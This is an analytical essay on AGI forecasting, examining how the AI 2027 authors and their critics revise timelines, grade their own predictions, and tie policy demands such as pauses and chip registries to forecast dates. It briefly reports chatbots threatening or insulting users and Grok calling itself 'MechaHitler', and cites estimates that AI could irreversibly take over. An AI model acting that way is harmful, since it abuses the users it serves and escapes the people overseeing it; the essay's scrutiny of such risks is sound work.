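The story is now in doubt, so it is weaker evidence that committed people, AI forecasters included, generally respond to failure this way. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed archives to argue that the group had sought converts long before the predicted date. One leading member had sent press releases that summer and lost his job at a university health centre after trying to convert student patients. After the prophecy failed, Martin recanted and the group dissolved. Kelly also found that Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted he had "precipitated" the climax.

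Researchers who looked for the same effect in other groups generally didn't find it. Among Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, failed predictions led to less recruiting. Kelly adds that historians are more likely to notice sects that survive a failed prophecy than those that vanish. Two of five groups that an influential review had listed as survivors fell apart immediately.

Kelly may have overstated his case, as a commenter in the forum thread *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* suspected, but the commenter had read neither the book nor the archives, so the suspicion is weak evidence. Even if Festinger and his colleagues were entirely right, they studied one small group, several of whose members were researchers in disguise, so their findings can't show how AI forecasters behave.

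The comparison also fits the facts poorly. Martin was certain of her date and explained its failure after it had passed, whereas AI 2027 gave probabilities and its forecasters postponed their dates more than two years before the end of 2027. The excuse that the believers' goodness had prevented the flood does have a possible parallel. If companies slow AI down and AGI doesn't arrive, the forecasters could say that their warnings prevented it. But they stated that exception in advance, which Martin did not do for her flood.

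### Revising in both directions

The authors reply to the charge that they revise in both directions. They had an example by April 2026, when the AI Futures Project had moved its dates about 18 months earlier over three months. This is a good answer to the claim that they only ever postpone, because someone trying to protect a forecast from refutation has no reason to bring its deadline forward. The authors made their forecast much easier to prove wrong when they returned to 2027 in November 2026, with less than 14 months left before the end of 2027.

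The fact that forecasts have moved in both directions doesn't answer Krishnan's objection. A government can't rebuild its policy every quarter, and forecasts that go from 2027 to 2030 and back are hard to use even if each change was reasonable. Movement in both directions also doesn't show that each revision predicted the same event and reported the same statistic, so each one needs checking separately.

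The AI Futures Project used one definition, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, to compare the authors' main AGI forecasts from April 2025 and January 2026, so those forecasts concern the same event. Readers at the time had more trouble comparing dates, because when FutureSearch collected the forecasters' new ones in autumn 2025, it couldn't be sure which outcome each forecaster had in mind. One of them, Nikola Jurkovic, had moved his median from about three years away to about four, but his forecast was for AI that could automate over 95% of the remote jobs of 2022. The longer record also mixes events. Kokotajlo's entry for November 2023 was a forecast of when AI could do 99% of remote jobs.

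The forecasters did not pass the test on statistics until January, when they published their old medians alongside the new ones. Their main reasons for the later dates were a rebuilt model and evidence that AI had slowed some programmers down. Similar reasons had also led to earlier dates. In December 2024 Lifland moved his median three years earlier, partly because the first model's early results surprised him, and in November 2025 he moved it two years later because of the second model's results. In 2026 both forecasters moved their dates earlier in response to METR's data.

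They also admitted their errors. In the published history, Lifland says that he "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks, and says twice that he has forgotten why he changed his mind. Those two changes, both from 2024, fail that test because a forecaster can't be held to a reason he has forgotten, but he could easily have invented a more flattering one. Kokotajlo was less forthright in November 2025, when he said his dates had become "a bit longer still", although they had moved by about two years in seven months.

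So lengthening the timelines was mostly fair, but their April 2025 figures still count. FutureSearch quotes Lifland in June 2025 giving AGI a 15–20% chance by 2027, and that forecast remains on his record whatever he has written since.

By Lakatos's standard, however, the rebuilt model has done badly, because METR's report contradicts the model's new prediction that AI would speed up research only modestly before it could do all the coding. If METR is right, the later dates forecast in 2025 were an honest mistake, and the critics who welcomed them as a return to realism were also mistaken.

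In December 2025, the Automated Coder replaced the Superhuman Coder as the milestone being forecast. A Superhuman Coder does all of a company's coding as well as its best engineer, faster and more cheaply. An Automated Coder is an AI that the company would keep in preference to its engineers. Any Superhuman Coder would surely meet that definition, but so might an AI that was a little worse than the best engineer and cheap enough to run in enormous numbers. The new milestone is therefore easier to reach, and the revision fails the test that the old and new forecasts be about the same event.

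The revision did not help the authors look right. In April 2025 Lifland's median for the harder milestone was 2030, and in January 2026 his median for the easier one was early 2032. His forecast for a single milestone therefore moved later by at least the gap between those dates, and probably by more. Comparing the two dates directly would suit an author who wanted to hide the size of the shift.

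In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues changed their main milestone again, to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is harder to reach than either earlier one. This time they provided the missing comparison by including Kokotajlo's earlier forecast for the same milestone, and Lifland gave his own old median in a comment. Their statistic for AGI was less useful, because the post's summary gives a range of 35–65% for the whole team. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2028, an author who said 35% should get quite a different score from one who said 65%.

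Their wording for AGI has also changed. In April they defined Top-Expert-Dominating AI as "at least as good as" top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November they called it "better than" them at virtually all tasks, and elsewhere in the same post they described it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. Most white-collar workers aren't top experts, so an AI could plausibly meet the last description without meeting the other two. The differences may be only loose phrasing, but the authors should choose one definition before they can see which one favors their forecast.

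In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the length of the tasks he required an Automated Coder to handle from three years to one. The definition of an Automated Coder stayed the same, so he was still giving a median for the same event, even though this revision looks most like moving the goalposts because it made the requirement easier to meet. He also disclosed the old figure, the new one and his reason for the change.

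The weak point is Kokotajlo's reason for the revision, "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". The model's high score on METR's tests had already helped to bring his date forward. Its impressiveness justifies a further change only if the model was more useful than its score would suggest. Otherwise, he was counting the same evidence twice. There is also no record of him raising the requirement after a disappointing model. Lifland saw the same model, and the update lists no such change for him. The revision therefore fails the test of a binding reason, or at least hasn't passed it. Kokotajlo could fix this by stating what a model with a given score should be able to do in practice, and by raising the requirement if the next model can't do it.

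### Has AGI always been 20 years away?

Sceptics often cite the field's history to justify their suspicion of any revision. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined how common such forecasts were. In a collection of 257 statements about the future of AI, going back to Alan Turing in 1950, they found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and recent forecasts looked much like old ones that had already failed. The data didn't support the joke that people predict AGI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

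If people in 1965 and 2005 both thought AGI was about 20 years away, the predicted date had moved back 40 years in 40 years, and forecasters had learned little from four decades of research about how far away AGI was. But most of these forecasts came from different people, so they are poor evidence about how any individual revises. A forecaster can also keep predicting that AGI is the same number of years away without contradicting herself, if she thinks the chance of it arriving in the next year never changes.

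More recent dates don't follow the old pattern. Between 2018 and April 2025, Kokotajlo's median moved about 42 years earlier, from about 2070 to 2028. He later pushed it back by two and a half years, a small change by comparison. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) gives his date as 2028 or 2029. His earlier range began in late 2030, so the date has moved closer, but nobody knows what probability he attaches to "could".

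Anthropic's Jack Clark has also moved his date for AI that can improve itself without people, from 2028 to 2027. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), he had argued in an essay that the main unknown was whether AI could be creative, and said at the start of 2026 that it hadn't yet shown this in a major way. He changed his mind after some mathematical results that looked creative to him and a new test of judgement in AI research, in which Anthropic's best entry beat a baseline from 24 human experts. He does fairly well on the test of a binding reason because he named the condition beforehand. However, he decides for himself what looks creative, and the research test doesn't cover choosing which problem to study, which may need the most creativity.

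Elon Musk's predicted dates do get later. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, quotes his guess in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 Musk wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. He was now predicting something harder and no longer called it a guess, and he didn't mention the earlier date or explain the change. Marcus is right to complain about this, and about journalists who repeat such forecasts without looking up the previous ones.

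### Holding sceptics to the same tests

Marcus himself wrote in November 2025 that "AGI ain't actually coming in 2027" and that it wouldn't come during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Both forecasts are unhedged and have clear deadlines, so they are easier to refute than most of the claims he criticizes.

His reasoning for them is less sound. In May 2025 he wrote that there was probably a very small chance of events going exactly as the scenario described. That is true of almost any detailed story, including one in which AGI arrives in 2027 by another route. By November he was denying that AGI would come in 2027 at all, a much bolder claim that his criticism of the story's details didn't support.

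Marcus also cited Kokotajlo's later date as a reason to reconsider everything, and said Kokotajlo was "now with me" in thinking that AGI probably wouldn't come this decade. A median around 2030 does put the chance by the end of 2029 slightly below half, but "probably won't" could describe a 45% chance or a 2% chance. If Marcus counts Kokotajlo's move to 2030 as evidence against early AGI, he should count the return to 2027 as evidence for it. He could answer that Kokotajlo's opinion was never worth much, but that would also apply to the postponement he cited.

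In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic looked forward to gloating at Christmas 2027. One of the AI 2027 team replied under the post that they all expected AGI later than 2027 too, and asked for the date by which the sceptic thought AGI was 50% likely. Without that date, nobody could tell whether the two sides disagreed by two years or fifty.

Sceptics, like forecasters, should be held to the measures they choose. In 2026 the blog Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027's good marks for pace came mainly from things like benchmark scores and data centres. By the AI 2027 team's own estimate, AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. A member of the team replied that AI companies' revenue was now above the scenario's figure, which may be true but doesn't answer the objection. In November METR's report suggested that the speed-up from AI had overtaken the scenario's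 prediction. Critics who thought this measure mattered most when it was low must now either accept the higher estimate or explain what is wrong with it.

Critics most often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts when AI passes a test and the sceptics ask for a harder one. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, began to win games against the world champion in 1996. Hofstadter said that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. He changed the standard, but the revision was fair because he stated his earlier belief and admitted it was wrong.

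His case is also the best argument for raising the standard. People choose a benchmark because they think only a system with some broader ability could pass it. If a system passes but plainly lacks that ability, they have learned that the benchmark was a poor proxy. For example, someone who had chosen chess as a test of general intelligence would have to call Deep Blue generally intelligent if they kept that test.

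François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, has used this defence carefully. He thinks large language models are a dead end on the way to AGI. When an OpenAI model did very well on the first version of his puzzles in December 2024, he called it a surprising and important advance but said it wasn't AGI. He also said that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. That standard doesn't depend on any one benchmark, so a new set of puzzles applies it instead of replacing it. But the standard would be firmer if he said how long people must search for such tasks before giving up.

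Others have been vaguer. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, wrote that language models were improving on ARC-AGI but that none had come close to hitting the mark, without saying what score would be close. When the third version of the test came out in March 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reported a best score of about 0.5%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the conditions ARC Prize uses to compare models, and 99.9% with extra software features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI, which is consistent with Chollet's standard, but it is hard to say that a model scoring 62.7% hasn't come close.

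Even a sceptic who fairly raises the bar should become less confident. Suppose he is 90% sure that language models are a dead end. He gives them a 10% chance of passing a new benchmark within a year if he is right, and a 50% chance if he is wrong. If they pass, his odds of being right fall from 9:1 to 1.8:1, which leaves him 64% sure. He may reasonably decide that the benchmark was flawed and design a better one. If he gives the same two probabilities for the new benchmark and the models pass it too, he should be only 26% sure. If he still says 90%, he has moved the goalposts.

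## Urgency that stays when the date moves

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project still advised people to prepare for AGI soon, although its forecasters expected it years later than they had the previous spring. Sceptics find this suspicious because if someone asks for the same action whether AGI is two years away or ten, the forecast seems to make no difference to the conclusion.

The suspicion is sometimes right. But a forecast can also change a great deal without changing what it makes sense to do.

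### The case for acting early

Only the part of a possible loss that a measure would prevent counts in the measure's favour, though people who defend early action usually begin with the size of the whole loss. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, gives illustrative figures for the risk that AI irreversibly takes over. The chance is 75% if companies go at full speed from an Automated Coder to AGI, and about 40% if the government enforces limits on risk. On these figures, the limits would avoid about 35 percentage points of the risk, which is less than half of it.

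The next premise is that preparation takes years. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog in late 2025, Nick Marsh urged America to prepare for a deal with China under which each country could check what the other was training. He wanted engineers to design equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. An agency would then have to train a few thousand people to install and inspect it. Marsh added that a deal becomes harder to verify the longer it is delayed, because China makes more of its own chips and there are more chips worldwide to track down.

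If the loss is large and preparation is slow, even a modest chance of early AGI may justify starting now. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project said it had believed since April 2025 that AGI and superintelligence "might be built soon, and thus we should be prepared", and that it could not confidently predict a year. Neither belief includes a probability, so the project could hold both after any revision that left early AGI possible.

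Greenblatt, who doubted Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, wrote in his Redwood Research post that his own 6% estimate was "still high enough that it is very concerning". He also thought society was "massively underpreparing", because he considered such AI plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Someone who rejects a 2027 forecast can therefore want much the same preparations as someone who accepts it.

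### When a lower probability changes nothing

The argument is easier to check as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that AGI arrives early, *L* the loss a measure would avoid if it does, and *C* the cost of the measure. On average, the measure is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / *L*

The threshold is *C* / *L*. Suppose a registry of AI chips costs 5 units and would avoid a loss of 100 if AGI came early, so its threshold is 5%. Suppose also that a long pause in AI development costs 300 units and would avoid a loss of 1,000, so its threshold is 30%. The table shows the expected gain from each policy after subtracting its cost.

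| Chance of early AGI | Registry | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +35 | +100 |
| 15% | +10 | −150 |
| 3% | −2 | −270 |

A forecaster who lowers her probability of early AGI from 40% to 15% should keep asking for the registry but stop asking for the pause. The registry is still worth having, though its expected benefit is smaller, which matters if it competes with other projects for money.

So a forecaster can legitimately leave her advice unchanged when the threshold for acting is low. But she then shouldn't present the date as her reason, because a 15% chance supports the registry as well as a 40% chance does. Whether AGI will come in 2027 or 2030 can't settle whether to build the registry, and if 2027 passes without AGI, an audience that accepted the registry because of that date may want to scrap it. *AI 2027* opened with a reason that would have lasted longer, calling it "strikingly plausible"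 that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade.

Some experts cite changes in forecasts as a reason to prepare. Several participants in a discussion described in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) noted that expert forecasts had shortened over time, and according to the report, this strengthens the case for early precautions. Anyone who argues this way has to accept that longer forecasts weaken the case. The participants' estimates also varied widely, and such disagreement is a steadier reason for cheap precautions because it doesn't depend on which way forecasts last moved.

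The most alarming year can also be the wrong one to cite for a slow project. At the start of 2025, the forecaster in the invented table of AGI dates gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 13% chance of arriving in 2028. Suppose a preparation takes three years and is useless until finished. Work started at once would finish at the start of 2028, too late for AGI in 2027, and work started a year later would finish at the start of 2029. The delay therefore does harm only if AGI arrives in 2028, so her 20% for 2027 is no reason to avoid it. Most real preparations help a little before they are complete, so 2027 would usually matter somewhat, but less than its place in the headline suggests.

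### Early dates have costs

When Marcus attacked the postponed forecast in November 2025, he complained partly about cost, writing that America was rebuilding its economy "at enormous expense around a myth". He thinks advocates of urgency leave much of *C* out of the formula.

Much of this spending goes on data centres that companies build to develop and sell more capable AI. AI 2027 did not call for those data centres, so their cost is not part of the cost of a chip registry or a safety inspection. Publishing the forecast could still add to the spending, because a government that hears "AGI in 2027" may decide to race for it. Forecasters who advertise an early date have to consider how people are likely to react, as well as how they would like them to react.

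One reply is to recommend only cheap measures. *Radical Optionality*, an online essay, argues for policies that keep a government able to respond later, and claims that they would place negligible burdens on AI companies, with taxpayers bearing the cost. This reply works for registries and committees, but not for a pause. In its August post, the AI Futures Project considered requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable.

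The AI Futures Project went further in July 2026, when it proposed that America and China delay superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence would bring new medicines, some people would die waiting for them. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, arguing that people must avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the growth. He is claiming that *L* is very large, which justifies the delay only if the delay would remove enough of the risk.

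A government can also choose measures that do little harm if AGI turns out to be far off. The AI Futures Project suggests barring companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it was trained. This rule would slow companies a lot if AI is about to take over the research, but very little if AI contributes little to it. The project points out that people who doubt rapid self-improvement might accept the rule for this reason.

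In the extreme case, a measure has a cost only if AGI is near. The probability then multiplies both sides of the formula and cancels, leaving *L* > *C*. A commitment to slow down once AI reaches a stated ability comes close to this case, since companies bear most of the cost only after AI reaches that ability, so its supporters have no reason to change their advice when their forecast dates move.

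### Tiny probabilities and hidden thresholds

If the loss is a million times the cost, the threshold is one in a million, and an advocate can justify almost anything by making the imagined loss bigger. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises his victim an astronomical reward in exchange for the victim's wallet. If the victim doubts him, the mugger can make up for it by promising a larger reward.

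AI forecasters can answer that 6%, 20% and 50% aren't tiny, and that people insure their houses against much smaller chances of fire. This answer works while forecasters rely on such figures, but not for someone who drops from 20% to 1% and then to 0.01% while insisting each time that the figure is high enough to justify urgency. The lower her threshold, the less a track record can show whether the probability is above it.

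Measures to reduce the risk from AGI may also cause enormous losses. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if America stopped, so a longer pause by America alone could give China the lead. Marsh concedes that bringing more AI experts into the government could help the executive concentrate power, though he considers this a minor drawback. Given such dangers, a minute chance of catastrophe from AGI isn't enough to settle whether to act, because a minute chance of some other catastrophe may outweigh it. Advocates then need evidence about which catastrophe is more likely.

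In 2025, the AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* told readers not to take extreme uncooperative actions despite the urgency, and to avoid anything that seems very bad by common-sense ethics. This rules out the worst things people might try to justify by citing a small probability of early AGI, but it doesn't settle how much a government should spend.

A forecaster who never states her threshold can say after every revision that her probability is still above it, even if her probabilities are reasonable. Nobody knows *L* or *C* well enough to calculate a threshold, but she can give a range, such as 5–20%, and what she does will narrow it. If she keeps demanding a measure at 40%, 20% and 10%, her threshold must be below 10%, provided the costs and benefits haven't changed. If no probability would make her drop the demand, her forecast isn't one of her reasons for making it.

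Opponents of regulation should answer the same question. A sceptic who rejects a pause because he gives AGI only a 5% chance of arriving soon should say whether he would support one at 30%. If he would reject a pause at any probability, his low estimate isn't his reason either.

### What the AI 2027 authors asked for

The authors and their colleagues have published advice alongside most of their forecasts, so outsiders can compare the two.

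In 2025 the AI Futures Project told readers to "act with urgency but not certainty". It warned that humanity might have only two years left, but told those who couldn't help yet to consider preparing for AGI after 2027. Separately, it described a world ready for an intelligence explosion, where governments had invested tens of billions in preparation, companies held back better AI if they couldn't make a strong case that it was safe, and development slowed if safety required it. Marsh made his recommendations a few months later, when forecasts put AGI later. Besides the chip registry and the equipment for data centres, he wanted a congressional committee on AGI, perhaps limited to two years. His proposals weren't official positions, though most of the staff tentatively agreed with them.

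The July 2026 proposal, *AI 2040*, was much more drastic. The AI Futures Project called it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't intervened. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that *AI 2040*'s six authors think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists the main terms, which include the publication of research from the leading training centres and a ban on rapid intelligence explosions. If the deal broke down, new computing power built under it would be destroyed.

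| Time | Forecasts | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Team's AGI medians from 2028 to 2032 | Prepare, require evidence of safety, slow down if necessary |
| Late 2025 | AGI around 2030 (Kokotajlo) and 2035 (Lifland) | Committee, chip registry, preparation for a deal |
| July 2026 | Latest published AC medians: mid-2028 and mid-2030 | American–Chinese deal to delay superintelligence to 2040 |
| August 2026 | AC medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 | Try moderate limits now, slow down aggressively at about AC |
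| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | Pause or slow down substantially at once, then reach an international agreement |

In 2026 the advice became more urgent as the forecast dates came closer. The best evidence that the forecasts contributed to this is a disagreement within the team in August. They all wanted to try moderate limits immediately and to slow AI aggressively once it reached about the level of an Automated Coder. Some thought it clearly good to start the aggressive slowdown immediately, while others thought that neutral or only weakly good. They attributed the split partly to their different forecasts. They all faced the same political situation, so it can't explain the difference.

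Someone who calls a measure neutral is in effect saying that her probability is close to her threshold for supporting it. The team didn't publish who held which view. If Lifland was neutral, his threshold would have been near a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027, roughly what his August forecast implied. By November he must have put that chance above 50%, and he joined the call for a pause. Someone whose threshold for supporting a measure with serious downsides lies between those two probabilities should change position in this way.

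The November demand also depends explicitly on the date. Lifland and colleagues wrote that "if SAR is coming in 2027, it is incredibly urgent to pause" or substantially slow frontier development. They added that companies were not on track to make such an AI safe, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training it. A reader who thinks 2027 very unlikely can reject this argument for an immediate pause and still accept the case for preparing. If Lifland and colleagues return to their August dates, they should press less hard for the pause.

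There is much less evidence that longer dates ever softened their advice. Marsh's list was modest, but he chose measures he was confident would help and didn't cite the longer dates. He already thought a deal to slow AI down over about ten years was much better than the alternatives. The AI Futures Project had been working on *AI 2040* for about a year by July 2026, so the work must have started while its forecasters were moving their dates later. The goal of a long slowdown therefore didn't depend on AGI in 2027, though the forecasts affected how soon the authors wanted it to begin.

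Other events may also have emboldened the authors. Shortly before the August post, for example, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support work on ways to slow automated AI development. A critic could still suspect that the authors increase their demands when their forecast dates move earlier but never reduce them when the dates move later. They could answer this only by withdrawing a demand after moving their dates later.

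### How to make urgency testable

Mowshowitz thinks it is equally bad for a plan to assume more time than 2027 allows or to assume that everything happens in 2027 and have no fallback. People who call for urgent action could avoid both mistakes by separating what they want at any realistic probability of early AGI from what they want only because AGI seems close.

For each measure they request, forecasters would name the event and the period in which the measure would help, give their current probability, and say how low it would have to fall before they withdrew the request. The AI Futures Project has suggested a comparable threshold for regulators, who might forbid companies to run more than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. The project could also set a threshold for its own demands.

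A forecaster might say that she wants a pause now because she thinks there is a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive by the end of 2027. She might add that she would drop this demand if the probability fell below 25%, unless new evidence changed her view of the pause's benefits or drawbacks, but that she would want a chip registry even at 5%. If her probability fell to 15% next spring and she still demanded the pause, she would have to explain what else had changed.

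## Graded predictions, bets and outside judges

A forecaster who promises to drop a demand when her probability falls below 25% still sets that probability herself. The promise is worth little unless other people can check her forecasts before the deadline. Forecasters and their critics have tried to make such checks by grading short-term predictions, examining models for flaws, comparing large groups of forecasters and betting money.

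### How AI 2027 did on 2025

AI 2027 includes dated figures for benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and other measures, so that its authors could find out early whether events were following the scenario. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the figures for 2025. For each one they estimated a "pace of progress", where 1 means reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. If events are unfolding roughly as described but more slowly, the average pace shows how much longer the rest of the scenario should take.

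| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%, but the figure depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. They therefore averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58–66%. A plain average of the 15 predictions gave 75%, and the median was 84%.

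An invented example shows why the gap is so large. Suppose all seven computing predictions have a pace of 1, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, have a pace of 0.55. The plain average is (7 + 8 × 0.55) / 15, or 0.76. The average of the five categories is (1 + 4 × 0.55) / 5, or 0.64. Averaging by category is reasonable because computing power matters to the authors mainly as a cause of ability, which they could measure directly. It also made their scenario look worse, so it is hard to argue that they chose it to flatter themselves.

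The measured pace also depends on the estimated starting point. AI's speed-up of research scored only 17%, mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Suppose forecasters think AI makes research 1.3 times as fast in April and predict 1.5 times by December. They later revise these figures to 1.1 for April and 1.33 for December. AI's contribution then grew slightly more than predicted (0.23 instead of 0.2), but measured from the original starting point it grew by only 0.03, or 15% of the predicted growth. This was the scenario's worst measure in February, but METR's report had reversed the verdict by November. A measure that changes this much with new estimates shouldn't carry much weight in either direction.

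In July 2026 the authors added a note raising the overall pace to about 75%. In August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. They had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been surprisingly slow, and the computing figures for late 2025. Dropping the benchmark scores probably raised the average, but dropping the computing figures may have lowered it, so it's unclear whether the change helped them. Readers can't tell how much of the rise from 65% came from faster progress and how much from the different list. Grading the original list again alongside the new one would have shown this.

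They also admitted some misses. China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and they judged that the leading American companies were less secure than in the story. Their biggest error was their forecast of how many Americans would name AI or technology as the country's most important problem. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed to be on people's minds much more than a year earlier. They may be right, but forecasters who miss on a measure they chose are likely to think this anyway.

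Grading helped to set the next forecast. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that a pace of 75% implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and a pace of 60% implied one in early 2028. He moved his own date one month earlier in response.

### What self-grading leaves open

Lifland and Kokotajlo made the predictions, chose the measures and graded the results. Their grade for coding time horizons shows how much discretion this gave them. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the expected pace when measured against a typical run of their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times when measured against the graph they had shown the public, which contained an error. They reported both figures, as they should have. A strict outsider would use the second, because readers in 2025 saw the graph and couldn't have known that the forecasters meant something else.

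Predictions in words leave even more room for interpretation. The scenario had said that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots had threatened or insulted users. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". The authors called this a potential counterexample but said it was unclear how much it counted, because users had partly provoked it and a footnote had excluded behaviour that users asked for. The footnote supports them, but a judge with no stake in the answer would have been more convincing.

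Grading the predictions for 2025 tests only the less controversial half of the scenario, however neutral the grader is. Until early 2027 the scenario describes fairly steady progress. Then AI takes over AI research and improves at extraordinary speed. Someone who accepts the first half but rejects the second has little reason to change their mind if the 2025 predictions score well. The authors seem to agree, since they expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. A commenter under the February post added that nobody can grade the scenario's claims about whether AIs share human goals until something goes badly wrong.

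Outsiders have graded other people's forecasts. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) assesses a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, predicted AGI by 2027. Of eight main predictions, it rates three as on track, two as still open, two as too early to grade, and one, that freely available models would fade, as clearly wrong. It also lists in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, a safeguard that AI 2027 could easily copy.

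A simpler kind of log collects dated claims from many people and marks them true or false. *2025 in AI predictions* records that someone expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, by the end of the year, when the best score was 37.2%. Such logs make it harder for people to forget what they said. But whoever keeps the log chooses the claims, and true-or-false marks don't distinguish a wild guess from a careful 60% forecast, so the share of false entries is weak evidence of how accurate forecasters are in general.

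### An outsider takes the model apart

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model behind AI 2027's dates. Titotal read the code and checked whether it did what the authors had described, which didn't require waiting for any prediction to come true or fail.

The most serious objection concerned how the model extended the trend in time horizons. The authors gave roughly 40–45% to a faster-than-exponential curve in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, all the later ones together with it take

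*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = *T* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*T*

With the authors' central figure of 4.5 months for *T*, AI's time horizon doubles infinitely many times in 45 months, so it becomes infinite whatever its starting value. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a Superhuman Coder, although the median moved to 2035.

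The date at which the original model reaches infinity depends heavily on the 10% figure. It would come after 90 months at 5% and after 30 months at 15%. Yet the model included no uncertainty about the figure, and titotal found no good evidence for it.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He conceded that a graph the team had posted wasn't typical of the model's results, an error that later complicated the grading. He also withdrew one argument for the faster curve, which took companies' shorter delays between training and releasing models as a sign that progress was speeding up. Shorter delays make progress look faster than it was. If an old model waited seven months for release and a new one waited one month, six more months passed between the two models than their release dates suggest. Lifland also agreed that the write-up had been unclear about where the team had replaced calculated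 values with its own judgement. The team paid titotal $500 under a bounty scheme for finding errors.

Lifland and titotal still disagree about how to forecast without good data. In titotal's view, the model's structure had very little evidence behind it. Lifland answered that a forecaster can't leave out an important factor just because nobody has measured it. He thought faster-than-exponential growth was plausible because going from hundred-year tasks to thousand-year tasks is probably a much smaller step for an AI than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He said that even someone who ruled out such growth but accepted the rest of the model should give Superhuman Coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

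Lifland also defended the model as the least bad one. A commenter objected that this was no defence, because forecasts aren't graded relative to one another. I think people who have to choose between published forecasts should want the least bad one, but they can't tell from its rank how much to trust it.

The best evidence that the review mattered is that the forecast changed afterward. Lifland first wrote that the critique wasn't strong enough to move the team's overall median significantly. He later amended the reply to say that the resulting changes might well do so, and in July he postponed his AGI median by two years.

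The authors had invited comments before publication, and by their account hundreds of people read at least part of the text. That review didn't catch these problems, perhaps because few reviewers will work through someone else's code unless they strongly suspect it is wrong. But relying on a hostile volunteer is risky, and $500 is poor pay for the work. Correcting a model also doesn't guarantee a better forecast. If METR's November report is right, Lifland's dates became less accurate during 2025, even though titotal had found real mistakes. Other errors that titotal hadn't found may have been pushing the dates too late.

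### What a year of forecasts can settle

In surveys and tournaments, many people answer the same questions, so graders can compare forecasters who disagree. The AI Digest, which explains AI trends to the public, asked 421 people to forecast how AI would develop in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organization, published the results in an analysis it wrote with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

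| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
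| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

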